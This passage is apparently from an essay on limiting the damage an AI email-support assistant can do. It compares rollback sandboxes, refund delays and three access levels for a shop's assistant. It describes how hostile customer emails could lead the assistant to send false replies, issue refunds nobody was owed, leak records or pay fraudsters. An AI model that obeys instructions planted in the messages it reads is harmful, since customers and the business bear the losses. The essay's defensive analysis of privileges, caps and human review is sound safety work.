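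Unpredictable outputs matter much less when mistakes are easy to undo. Rashidi's survey includes DeltaBox, which can return an agent's environment to an earlier state in a few milliseconds, and a sandbox that groups actions so that they can be reversed together. The second system's developers reported that every rollback in their tests succeeded. An agent that rearranges files in such a sandbox can fail often and still be useful.

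Rollback works only on things the sandbox controls, so it can't recall an email or make a stranger forget an address. A delay can sometimes make an action reversible. If the shop holds each refund overnight before sending it to the payment service, an employee can cancel a suspicious batch in the morning, but honest customers wait a day longer for their money.

### The support assistant at three levels of access

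The shop could give its assistant any of these levels of access:

| Level | What the assistant can do | The worst a hostile email could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Look up the sender's orders and write a reply for an employee to send | An employee sends a false or harmful reply without noticing |
| Limited action | Also send replies itself and refund the sender's orders to the original card, up to £2,000 a day in total | False promises, and up to £2,000 a day in refunds that nobody was owed |
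| Broad action | Also read all customer records, pay new accounts and change customers' details | A £2 million leak, payments to fraudsters, and customers locked out of their accounts |

Drafting fits the official advice best, and few people would object to it, but employees have to check the drafts. If the shop gets 1,000 emails a day and each draft takes a minute to check, that adds up to about 17 hours of work a day. Approval fatigue will probably set in here too, although a support worker can judge a reply about a kettle more easily than most people can judge a computer command. The shop could reduce the checking by using fixed text for routine answers and having people read the rest.

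The two views differ most over letting a model take limited actions. David C endorses a rule that a model reading somebody's message should have no more privileges than that person. The shop's refund tool meets the rule if it treats the assistant's requests as the customer's own. The tool also has to check each refund when the assistant requests it, which avoids the stale permissions in the agencies' scenario. With both safeguards, the shop can reasonably let the assistant act, because losses are capped and soon visible, and the shop can end the experiment at any time.

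The replies are harder to defend because nothing caps the harm they can do. A wrong delivery date is a nuisance, but if a customer asks whether a kettle with a cracked base is safe to use, a wrong answer could injure somebody, and insurance might not cover the claim. The shop should send safety questions to a person. A pharmacy whose customers mostly ask about doses would have to send so many questions to a person that it would be better off having its assistant only draft replies, even though that assistant would have the same tools as the shop's.

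Broad action fails on either view because it gives strangers' emails a route to privileged tools, which David C advises against, and goes well beyond the agencies' low-risk tasks. Caps and reversibility don't justify it either, since no cap applies to a leak and nobody can undo one. The shop can still get some of the benefits of the extra access by letting employees search all the records with ordinary software and having them approve payments to new accounts, while the assistant that reads customers' emails keeps its narrower permissions.
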